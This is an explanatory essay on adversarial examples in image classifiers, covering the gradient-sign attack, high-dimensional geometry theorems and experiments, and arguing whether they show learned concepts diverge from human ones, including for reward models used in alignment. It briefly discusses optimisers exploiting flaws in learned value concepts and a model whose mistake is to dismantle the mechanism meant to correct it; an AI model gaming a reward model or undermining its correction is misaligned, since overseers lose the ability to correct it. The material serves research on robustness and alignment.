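# Adversarial Examples as Evidence That Machine Concepts Differ from Human Concepts

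## The argument from misread images to misread values

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model changes its answer, even though people judge that the right answer is the same. Typically, the input is a photograph. A program that correctly labels a picture of a car mislabels a copy whose pixels differ too slightly for a person to notice. Computer scientists first described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. They have since made networks harder to fool, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

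Adversarial examples are a security problem for anyone who runs a spam filter or a self-driving car. Some researchers also argue that a program never learned what people mean by "car" if it labels photographs as people do but fails on copies that look the same to people. Programs that learn to recognise harm, honesty or human approval might have the same defect. That possibility matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because developers use such programs to decide which behaviour to reward.

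### How a classifier works and how to fool one

An image classifier is a function from pictures to labels. Its input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour at each pixel. A small picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten categories, has 3,072 numbers, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. The classifier assigns a probability to each label and outputs the label with the highest probability. Every possible picture is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the classifier divides that space into regions by label. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes.

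Developers produce the dividing rule by training a network instead of writing the rule by hand. They start with a network that has a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and feed it pictures that people have labelled. A loss function measures the network's error, and is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. The developers use calculus to compute the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. They nudge every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. They then test the network on ordinary inputs, meaning inputs that come from the same source as the training data and that nobody searched for or constructed.

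The same calculus also serves an attacker. Zack M. Davis (2024), in the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, points out that the property which makes networks trainable also makes them easy to fool. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change the picture so that the loss goes up. The simplest recipe comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

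$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its right label, $\theta$ the parameters and $J$ the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so each pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$, whichever way increases the loss. The attack adds $\eta$ to the picture.

A faint change to an image can matter because its effects add up across pixels. A simple linear model multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average absolute value of $m$, raising each pixel with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowering each pixel with a negative weight by $\epsilon$ increases the total by $\epsilon m n$. The total shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

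The attacker works within a perturbation budget, the largest change the rules of the test allow, as measured by a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. For CIFAR-10 the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital image. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The L2 distance between an all-black and an all-white picture of 224 by 224 pixels is about 388, and Davis gives about 130 as the typical distance between two photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. Changing every value in a picture of that size by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 12.

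The definition requires that people judge the right answer unchanged, which no program can check. A computer can search the allowed changes for the picture with the highest loss, but it cannot certify that the picture still shows a car, because its only tool for recognising cars is the classifier being tested. Davis says that adversarial examples "aren't machine-checkable". If the allowed changes are large enough, an attacker can gradually turn a photograph of a car into one of a dog, and a classifier that changes its answer along the way is working correctly.

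Researchers therefore use the budget as a substitute for human judgement. They choose one so small that they believe no permitted change could alter what the picture shows, and they give every image within it the original label. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed a change of 0.25 per pixel on handwritten digits. They justified this large budget by arguing that each pixel records little more than ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

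The standard score built on this convention is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the strongest known attacks within a stated perturbation budget. Any error in the score overstates the classifier's robustness, because a better attack may be found later. Salvatore and colleagues report that one conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 94.78 per cent on ordinary inputs and a robust accuracy of zero.

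### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. Given a classifier $f$, a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they wanted the change $r$ with the smallest L2 length such that $f(x+r)=l$ and every pixel of $x+r$ stayed between 0 and 1. They couldn't solve this exactly for a neural network, so they used an optimisation program that balanced the size of the change against the loss for the wrong label until the network gave that label.

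In "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues made every network they studied mislabel every picture they tried, using changes that are hard to see. In one demonstration, they altered randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, then a leading classifier, had labelled correctly, and it labelled all the altered versions "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

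The paper compared deliberate changes to images of handwritten digits with random noise. A classifier was still right about half the time under noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, whereas deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced classifiers' accuracy to zero. The networks were therefore fragile to changes in particular directions rather than to changes in general.

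For the other comparison, between networks, Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They altered test digits to fool one network, then fed them to a network trained on the other half. The smallest changes that fooled the first network produced an error rate of only 5 to 8 per cent in the second. When the researchers enlarged the changes by about two-thirds, the error rate rose to between 22 and 50 per cent, against under 3 per cent for random noise of the same strength. Because the altered digits also fooled networks trained on different data, their effect was not a quirk of one network.

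A year later Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the attack needs no elaborate optimisation. Their one-step method raised one digit classifier's error rate to 89.4 per cent, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 per cent. They also tried adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it, labelled with the answers people would give. This cut the error rate to 17.9 per cent, but the model was still highly confident in its wrong answers.

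The simplest and most instructive example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a model trained to tell 3s from 7s. It has one weight per pixel, so anyone can print its entire rule as a picture. The model misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary digits and 99 per cent of digits altered to fool it. To a human observer, the pattern used to alter them did not seem related to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

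Goodfellow and colleagues were also the first to describe the problem in terms of concepts. They wrote that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a row of painted fronts that looks real only from the road.

### The argument in six steps

The argument from misread images to misread values requires two more terms. A learned concept is the rule a trained model uses to sort all possible inputs into those that fall under a word and those that do not. Concept divergence occurs when the learned concept differs from the human one in ways that ordinary test inputs do not reveal.

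1. On ordinary inputs, a classifier and people nearly always give the same answer.
2. On slightly altered inputs they often give different answers.
3. So the learned concept differs from the human one, and ordinary tests do not reveal it.
4. Developers teach models evaluative concepts, those whose use involves a judgement of good or bad, such as harm, honesty or fairness, in the same way: from examples that people have labelled.
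5. So the learned versions of these concepts probably diverge from the human ones as well.
6. A system that searches hard for whatever scores best under a learned concept will find the places where it diverges.

Steps 1 and 2 are observations, though researchers usually assume the human verdict in step 2 rather than collect it. Step 3 follows from them by definition, because two rules that sort even one picture differently are different rules. But this makes step 3 a weak claim. By the same definition, two people who disagree about one blurred photograph have different concepts, and nobody worries about that. The size and kind of the divergence are what matter.

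Salvatore and colleagues took all the inputs to which a network assigns a given class with more than 90 per cent confidence, and estimated how many independent directions that set extends in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of a class, it was about 10. The comparison is somewhat uneven because it sets every input the network classifies confidently against existing photographs only, and people would also recognise cats in many pictures that no camera ever took. Still, the network's set includes pictures that look like pure noise to people, which even a broad human concept of "cat" would exclude.

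Step 4 is partly an observation. A reward model, for instance, is trained on human preferences, which are a kind of label, to score another model's answers. But "in the same way" overstates the similarity. The networks of 2013 learned from little besides pixels and labels, while a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about harm and honesty before anyone trains it to score answers.

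Step 5 is an argument by analogy, and most of the dispute is about this step. If image classifiers fail because of something inherent in learning any concept from a finite set of examples, a learned concept of harm should fail too, but it need not if the cause is some peculiarity of pixels. Step 6 is a forecast, and the image case is a direct model for it, because an attacker who follows the gradient is carrying out the kind of search that step 6 describes. Davis argues that a function that rates how good an action looks may be right almost always on natural inputs and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search.

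### Three things "concept" can mean

The word "concept" in this argument can mean at least three things. The first is the learned concept defined above, a sorting of all possible inputs. The second is an internal representation, a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to cars or to lies. Researchers look for these patterns with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to test whether that activity represents some piece of information. The third is an understanding that its owner can reason with. Someone who has the concept of a lie in this sense can explain what is wrong with a lie, notice a borderline case and change their mind about it.

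Adversarial examples show what a network outputs for given inputs, so they are direct evidence only about how it sorts images. They leave open whether a network that misclassifies a car still represents the car internally and loses it in the last stages of processing. In the first half of their paper, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the ordinary pictures that most strongly activated a unit, or a random combination of units, and found that those pictures shared recognisable features, such as a rounded lower stroke in handwritten digits. In the second half, they reliably fooled the same kinds of network. They noted that inspecting activity on a sample of inputs does not explain behaviour on the rest. A network can evidently have meaningful-looking internal patterns and still sort images very differently from people.

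The link to understanding is weaker still. A person who misjudges the lengths of two lines in an optical illusion still has the concept of equal length, and can check with a ruler. An image classifier turns pixels into an answer in one pass and has no way to check it. For this reason, a commenter on Davis's essay objected that a classifier amounts to raw perception with no loop for reflection and correction. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that good test results do not imply that models "truly understand" their tasks. They are right that test accuracy is poor evidence of understanding, but this does not show that a system able to reason about its own first impressions would lack it.

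How far the evidence from images applies to values depends a good deal on which kind of concept guides the system. The evidence is most relevant where a reward model's score alone determines which behaviour gets reinforced, because what matters there is how the reward model sorts cases.

### Who has made the argument, and who has disputed it

The best-known exchange took place in 2018, in the comments on a summary of Paul Christiano's research. Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems on human feedback, hoped to build assistants that learn to act in ways their overseers would approve of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, named two critical disagreements, one of which was over whether machine learning could fit the concept of overseer approval faithfully enough.

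Yudkowsky, whose comment Davis quotes at length, expected "weird squiggles in the learned function", meaning special inputs that look typical but break the labelling people had intended. He thought the adversarial examples known at the time were a sample of these squiggles, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. He also ventured a prediction that by the time anyone was building general AI out of machine learning, Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both discovery papers, would not have produced a competitive training method free of squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, though he would gladly see Goodfellow get a billion dollars to try.

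Christiano replied that the most reasonable and less mysterious guess was that classifying every small variation of every natural image correctly takes a bigger network, and so more data, than classifying most of them correctly. With a big enough network and enough data, he thought adversarial training would probably work, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite. He also questioned what "squiggles" meant beyond the familiar fact that models do badly on unfamiliar data, which developers can address by retraining on that data. He thought the harder case was one where even a few errors are too many, as when a model's mistake is to dismantle the mechanism meant to correct it.

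The two agree that conventional training does not eliminate adversarial examples. They disagree about whether capacity, data and adversarial training will, and Christiano does not say how much of each would be "enough".

In 2024, Stanislav Fort restated the argument as an analogy between vision and human values. People cannot write down the function they use to get from images to meanings, so engineers try to convey it to machines through examples. Alignment researchers try to convey human values by similarly crude means. In both cases, Fort argued, the copy agrees with the original on average and does well on fixed tests. Its failures are rare enough that random inputs almost never reveal one, but a deliberate search finds them everywhere. Fort saw adversarial training as patching these failures one at a time, and thought vision was the easier problem, which researchers should solve on the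 way to the harder one. Fort, Salvatore and Ganguli warned again in a 2026 paper that good behaviour over all possible images and texts may be harder to achieve than robust vision, which has resisted more than a decade of work. The analogy is persuasive about the limits of fixed tests, but less so about the difficulty of conveying values, because it assumes that values resemble vision in whatever respect makes vision hard.

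Davis worries that a machine may have learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" in place of birds, but is tentatively hopeful. Davis distinguishes two ways of getting a concept wrong. An older fear was that programmers would leave something out, and modern image generators have eased it, since they include details such as nostrils when they generate faces. The remaining danger is a concept that is complete on familiar cases but unreliable beyond them. Davis, who disclaims expertise, read the newer experiments on adversarially trained networks as a clue that better and perhaps more resource-intensive methods could fix this. One reader objected in the comments that adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and a source of correct labels. For images, limiting attacks to small pixel changes supplies both, but nobody has an equivalent for judging how good a situation is.

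Several replies to the argument recur in the literature. A participant in the forum discussion *deep learning is not unusually susceptible to adversarial examples* sketches a geometric one, that in a space of very many dimensions even a small rate of ordinary error puts some error close to almost every input. Another reply is that classifiers rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice, so the networks have learned something true about the data. A third is that people also misread images after small changes of the right kind. Others point to adversarially trained networks, which an attacker can often fool only by changing the image enough that people see something different too. Some argue that larger models trained on more data come to use the same cues as people. Finally, according to the natural abstractions hypothesis, some summaries of the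 world are so useful for prediction that many different learners, human and artificial, will arrive at them.

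## What the geometry of high-dimensional spaces explains

The geometric reply is that in thousands of dimensions, a small rate of ordinary error is enough to give a classifier adversarial examples. On this account, even if a network shared the human concept of a car almost perfectly, an attacker would still find a misclassified image very close to almost every photograph.

### Why aimed changes do more than random ones

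Part of the reply is arithmetic. In the linear model, if all weights have the same absolute value $m$, an attacker can shift the score by $\epsilon m n$. If a coin toss decides the direction of each pixel's change instead, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is only $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$. The attacker's change moves the score $\sqrt{n}$ times as far, although both changes are equally large under either norm. This factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 388 for a photograph with 150,528 values.

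This accounts for the early finding that networks tolerate heavy noise but fail under much weaker deliberate changes. But not every such rule is fragile. A program that sorts photographs into bright and dark by adding up all the pixel values also has equal weights, and the factor of 388 applies to it too. Yet changing each pixel by up to 8/255 would rarely fool it, because the average brightness of most photographs differs from the dividing line by more than that. Fragility depends on how far the score moves compared with its distance from the decision boundary. Salvatore and colleagues raise another difficulty. Attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time beat the one-step attack, which suggests that networks are not simply linear near each picture.

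### How a small region can be close to everything

A sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions is the set of all lists of $n$ numbers whose squares add up to 1. Because $n$ coordinates share that total, each is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. For large $n$, the values of any one coordinate follow almost exactly a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. If we treat that coordinate as height above the equator, nearly the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator, an effect called concentration of measure.

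Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of the surface, and all its errors sit in a cap around the north pole. In a normal distribution, 1 per cent of values are more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the cap begins at a height of $2.33/\sqrt{n}$. The half of all points that lie above the equator are within about $2.33/\sqrt{n}$ of an error, and 99 per cent of all points are within about twice that distance. By contrast, two random points are about 1.41 apart, since the median distance on a sphere of radius $r$ is $r\sqrt{2}$ (*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, 2018).

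| Dimensions | Half of all points lie this close to an error | 99% of all points lie this close |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.104 | 0.208 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.042 | 0.084 |
| 150,528 (photograph) | 0.006 | 0.012 |

The best case for the classifier is that its errors form a cap. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shape of a given size expands least, shows that errors covering the same area in any other shape are at least as close to the rest of the sphere. Even cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only roughly doubles the distances, because it moves the edge of the cap from 2.33 to 4.75 standard deviations.

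### The spheres experiment

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested whether trained networks behave like this. They trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point came from. The spheres were in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. After 50 million training points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then started at random points on the inner sphere and followed the gradient without leaving the sphere, so the right answer could not change. On average they reached an error after a distance of 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

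The design avoids a weakness of image experiments, because nobody has to judge whether the altered input still belongs to its class. It also allowed a proof. For any model whatever, the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\mu$ is the share of the sphere that the model gets wrong and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A $\mu$ of 1 per cent gives the 2.33 of the worked example. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the errors were about as far away as this limit allows. On this task, then, the only way to become much harder to fool is to make far fewer errors.

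The same paper contains an experiment that fits the geometric reply less comfortably. The researchers also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary they could write down in full:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

Here the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation, and the $\alpha_i$ are numbers that the network learns. The rule is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ lies between about 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, all 500 did. With a million training points, more than half fell outside the range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points because its mistakes about individual coordinates cancelled in the sum. The researchers calculated that a similar model in 2,000 dimensions could ignore 62 per cent of its input and still err only about once in $10^{14}$ cases. When they started one network at a perfect solution and kept training it, the average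 loss fell further, but adversarial examples returned within 1,000 steps, because training rewards good average performance and gives no special weight to the worst case.

A network that has most of its coefficients wrong yet passes 20 million tests is a clear case of concept divergence. The right rule was simple. A program that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 never errs, and no change shorter than 0.15 can fool it. Geometry explains why ordinary tests missed the network's wrong rule and why an attacker found its errors nearby, but the rule is still wrong.

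### Theorems for other spaces

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the result from points spread evenly over a sphere to every space in which concentration of measure holds, meaning that any set containing half of the probability is close to most of the rest. If a classifier errs on 1 per cent of inputs, for example, concentration implies that at least half of all inputs are close to an error. Applying concentration again to that half shows that almost all inputs are. When an input consists of $n$ independent blocks, an attacker can cause an error by changing on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ of them. The paper left open whether concentration holds for photographs.

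Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did without the assumption that the classifier makes errors. They considered any rule that divides a sphere into labelled regions, and any class whose region covers no more than half of it. They proved that a random member of the class is either misclassified or within $\epsilon$ of a point with a different label, with probability at least

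$$1 - V_c\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{n-1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\right)$$

The constant $V_c$ is the ratio of the class's highest density to the density of a uniform distribution over the sphere. The guarantee is strong when members of the class are spread out, but it weakens as they become more concentrated and is worthless if they are concentrated in a small enough area.

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube rather than on a sphere, so Shafahi and colleagues also proved a version of their result for the cube. If a class is spread evenly over the cube, a change of L2 length 1 is enough to change the label of more than 99.9 per cent of its members. For comparison, opposite corners of the CIFAR-10 cube are 55 apart. The guarantee is much weaker under the L-infinity norm, which researchers usually use to limit the size of changes to CIFAR-10 images.

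Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the even spread with something closer to photographs. They assumed that a generator produces each image from $d$ random numbers with a normal distribution, as many image-generating networks do, and that the generator is smooth, so that it never stretches a distance by more than a factor $L$. If no class makes up more than half of the images, at least this share of them lies within $\eta$ of an image that the classifier labels differently:

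$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/2L^2}$$

Setting $\eta$ to $2L$ gives more than 80 per cent. If a typical image has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$ and $L$ is 1, a change of $2L$ is a fifth of the image's length for $d = 100$ and a fiftieth for $d = 10{,}000$. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers which nearly always agree must share adversarial changes. This is relevant to the finding that digits altered to fool one network also fooled networks trained on other data. However, the theorem guarantees only that some shared change exists, and an attacker may find a different one on the first network.

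These theorems use different definitions of an adversarial example. Gilmer, Mahloujifar and their colleagues count an altered input only if the classifier gets it wrong. Shafahi, Fawzi and their colleagues count any small alteration that changes the classifier's answer, even if the correct answer changes too. Their results therefore hold even for a classifier that makes no mistakes, so they cannot show that anything is wrong with a learned concept. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) cannot show this either, because it applies similar geometry to networks with random weights, which have not learned any concepts.

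### Do photographs and people fit the assumptions?

A theorem about any classifier also applies to human vision. People look at the same photographs, with the same number of dimensions, but small changes fool them much less easily than they fool ordinary networks. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if people are robust, no smooth, high-dimensional generator can describe natural images, so one of the assumptions behind the bound must be false.

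This objection is weaker against the theorems that start from an error rate. When researchers take the shared human verdict as the truth, that verdict has no errors by definition, so the theorems do not apply to it. They would still apply to an individual who disagrees with the majority on 1 per cent of pictures, if pictures were as spread out as the theorems require. Photographs do not seem to be, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, which confines photographs to a minute part of the cube.

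Shafahi and colleagues showed how much this matters by enlarging MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels. They replaced each pixel with a block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions but no content. They proved that the limit on robustness stays the same once the size of the perturbation is scaled to match. CIFAR-10 pictures have nearly as many dimensions as digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,072 and 3,136), but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool. They concluded that the main cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the data rather than dimension as such, and called the question in their title ill-posed.

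*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) examines when a robust classifier can exist. It calls data concentrated if nearly all of it lies in a tiny volume. This is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, where the data spread so widely that every sizeable set is close to almost all of the data. The paper proves that if some classifier withstands changes of length $\epsilon$, at least one class must have nearly all its members in a volume no greater than a constant times $e^{-n\epsilon}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. This is because members that withstand such changes must lie at least $\epsilon$ inside their class's region, and in many dimensions, trimming even a thin layer off a region removes almost all its volume.

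Concentrating each class in a tiny volume does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might occupy the same volume. Pal and colleagues therefore added the condition that the classes be more than $2\epsilon$ apart, except for a small overlap. A robust classifier then exists, and it assigns each class its own small region plus a margin of $\epsilon$ on all sides. They constructed an example on the same sphere that Shafahi and colleagues had studied. One class is packed so tightly around a single point that the impossibility bound does not rule out a robust classifier, and a flat boundary separates the classes robustly. Since people classify photographs robustly, photographs probably have this structure. The proof shows that a robust classifier exists but gives no general method for learning one from examples.

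In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated how much of the adversarial example problem concentration of measure causes in real collections of pictures, without training a classifier. They searched for a set of pictures that was as large as a good classifier's error set but grew as little as possible when they added every picture within the perturbation budget of one already in the set. The size of the enlarged set estimates the lowest error rate under attack that any classifier with that many ordinary errors could achieve.

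| Pictures and budget | Lowest error rate under attack that concentration allows (estimate) | Error rate of a robust network under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, L2 1.5 | 2.12% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 29.21% | 52.96% |

On CIFAR-10, concentration could account for at most about 29 of the 53 percentage points, and perhaps fewer, since a better search might find a set that grows less. The networks in the comparison were also among the most robust of their time, and ordinary networks do far worse. Fawzi and colleagues found a bigger gap with their own bound, which implies that a change of no more than 10 per cent of a picture's length can fool any classifier on a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures. About 0.02 per cent was enough for the two conventional networks they tested, and about 0.2 per cent for an adversarially trained one. They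 suspect that their bound is loose, but it is 50 to 500 times larger than these changes, so the true limit could be much lower and still be well above what the networks achieved.

Later work has revised how researchers estimate the limit. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) describes a search over simpler shapes that needs fewer samples in theory. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that such searches ignore what the pictures show. With two overlapping clouds of points, for instance, the search puts the errors at the far edge of one cloud, where the cases are easiest and no sensible learner would go wrong. They therefore restricted the search to pictures whose labels people disagree about, using a version of the CIFAR-10 test set that many people had labelled. This produced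 much lower estimates of achievable robustness. Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous pictures may explain more of the vulnerability of adversarially trained networks than concentration does. If so, some of the remaining failures occur on pictures that people themselves disagree about, and do not show a network departing from a shared human judgment.

The geometric reply is therefore correct about some spaces but only partly correct about photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Even if the reply were wholly correct, it would not be very reassuring, because the theorems do not depend on what the labels mean. They would apply equally to a classifier of harm or honesty whose inputs had the required spread. Even if such a classifier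 were right about almost everything, a determined search would still find errors close to inputs it classified correctly.

### How big is the set of pictures a network calls a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues accept that high dimension is to blame but locate it elsewhere. They argue that what matters is the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class, rather than the dimension of the space or of the data. Training can change this set, whereas nobody can change the number of pixels. They call the set the network's perceptual manifold for the class:

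$$\mathrm{PM} = \{x \in [0,1]^D \;:\; p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of pixel values and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$ for picture $x$. To collect members of the set, the researchers start with random noise, follow the gradient that raises $p(c \mid x)$, and stop once it exceeds 0.9. They then measure the dimension of the collection in two ways.

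The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances along the collection's principal axes, it is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and $D$ if the variation is equal in every direction. The other measure, the two-nearest-neighbour estimate, compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. These distances are nearly equal when there are many dimensions and often differ widely when there are few. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples is enormous, so the researchers treat it as a lower bound.

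The CIFAR-10 figures already mentioned, about 3,060 for a conventional network and about 10 for real photographs, are participation ratios. The two-nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a conventional network's set and about 20 for photographs of a class.

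To show why this would make a network easy to fool, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the set with an ellipsoid of $d$ dimensions at a random place in the cube. The expected squared distance from a random picture to it is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2$$

where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, each of which adds 1/6. The second term covers any distance left over in the directions where it does extend. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance drops from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for a wide one of full dimension. Two random points in the cube have an expected squared distance of 512.

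The researchers also examined CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, to test whether the effect depends on training with fixed labels. CLIP scores how well a picture fits a text, and they collected pictures that scored at least 0.6 for phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom". The participation ratio of these pictures exceeded 135,000, compared with about 20 for real photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a string of random letters. The dimension was statistically indistinguishable from that for the real phrases, and both collections looked like noise.

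The control suggests that the measured dimension has little to do with bedrooms. It seems to reflect how easily small changes to the pixels push CLIP's output in any direction. The threshold also excludes practically every real photograph of a bedroom, because ordinary photographs score only about 0.3 for a simple phrase that describes them. The collection shows that CLIP gives its highest scores to noise, which matters to anyone who searches for high scores, but it does not describe the pictures that CLIP would sort under "bedroom" in normal use.

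Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to over 70 per cent. The more robust the network, the lower the dimension of its sets and the farther they were from random noise, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce the dimension. Even the most robust had an average participation ratio of about 250. One network with a robust accuracy of 71 per cent had unusually low ratios for deer, dogs and horses, between 80 and 140, and its samples for those classes looked like the animals. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43 per cent, no class had a ratio below about 1,400, and every sample looked like noise.

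### Whether the comparison is fair

The human side of this comparison consists only of existing photographs. But someone who sees a cat in a photograph also sees it in every copy with slightly altered pixels. Those copies form a small ball around the photograph, with all 3,072 dimensions. Strictly speaking, the human set therefore also has full dimension, and the two-nearest-neighbour estimate would in principle show this, given enough samples from each ball.

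This objection largely doesn't apply to the participation ratio, which weights directions by how much the pictures vary along them. Pixel values in photographs have a variance of roughly 0.06, while random changes of up to 8/255 add about 0.0003. Adding them raises the figure for photographs from 10 to about 10.1. A broader human set might include equal blends of photograph and random noise, many of which people could still recognise. That gives a figure of around 60, which is still far below 3,060, so the contrast with conventional networks remains. The contrast with the most robust networks is much less certain, because the gap between 60 and 250 is modest and the human set also includes drawings, cartoons and odd colours, whose effect on the figure nobody has measured.

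A set with full dimension can still be far from other pictures. In the ellipsoid formula, a full-dimensional ball with a radius of 1.7, the L2 length of a change of 8/255 to every value, has a squared distance of about 436 from a random picture, not much less than the 510 for a ten-dimensional set. A network's set is close to other pictures because it is wide in nearly every direction, so "dimension" is a slightly misleading name for this property. Salvatore and colleagues' claim that the mismatch in volume is exponential can still hold after this correction. If one set is twice as wide as another in each of 3,072 directions, its volume is $2^{3072}$ times as large.

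A separate problem is that every sample starts as noise. A million samples of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,060, so the conventional network's figure mainly shows that the gradient had to change the noise very little before the network classified it as a cat with high confidence. This is a striking failure that people don't share. But when samples stay this close to the noise, the dimension and the distance from noise partly measure the same thing, so the close relation between them across the 18 networks is weaker confirmation than it appears. The researchers did check the distances by starting from real photographs of other classes, and the results closely tracked those from noise, but they report no such check for the dimension.

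## Experiments on what image classifiers respond to

Geometry can explain why a network's errors lie close to ordinary pictures, but not what in an altered picture changes the network's answer. To people, the change looks like noise. If the network now labels the picture an ostrich, the change may exploit a defect in that particular network, or it may contain a pattern that really accompanies ostriches in photographs but that people ignore.

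### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defended the second view. A feature, in their sense, is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if for some positive $\rho$

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

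In other words, $f$ tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from the permitted set $\Delta(x)$, so that for some positive $\gamma$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can push the second average below zero. Suppose photographs of cats contain a checkerboard too faint for people to see, with alternate pixels 0.01 lighter and darker, and photographs of dogs contain the reverse. A program that averages over thousands of pixels could use this pattern to tell cats from dogs, and an attacker who may change each pixel value by 8/255, or about 0.03, could turn one checkerboard into the other.

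Ordinary training does not stop an image classifier from using patterns that people cannot point to, because the loss falls whenever the classifier uses something that predicts the label.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

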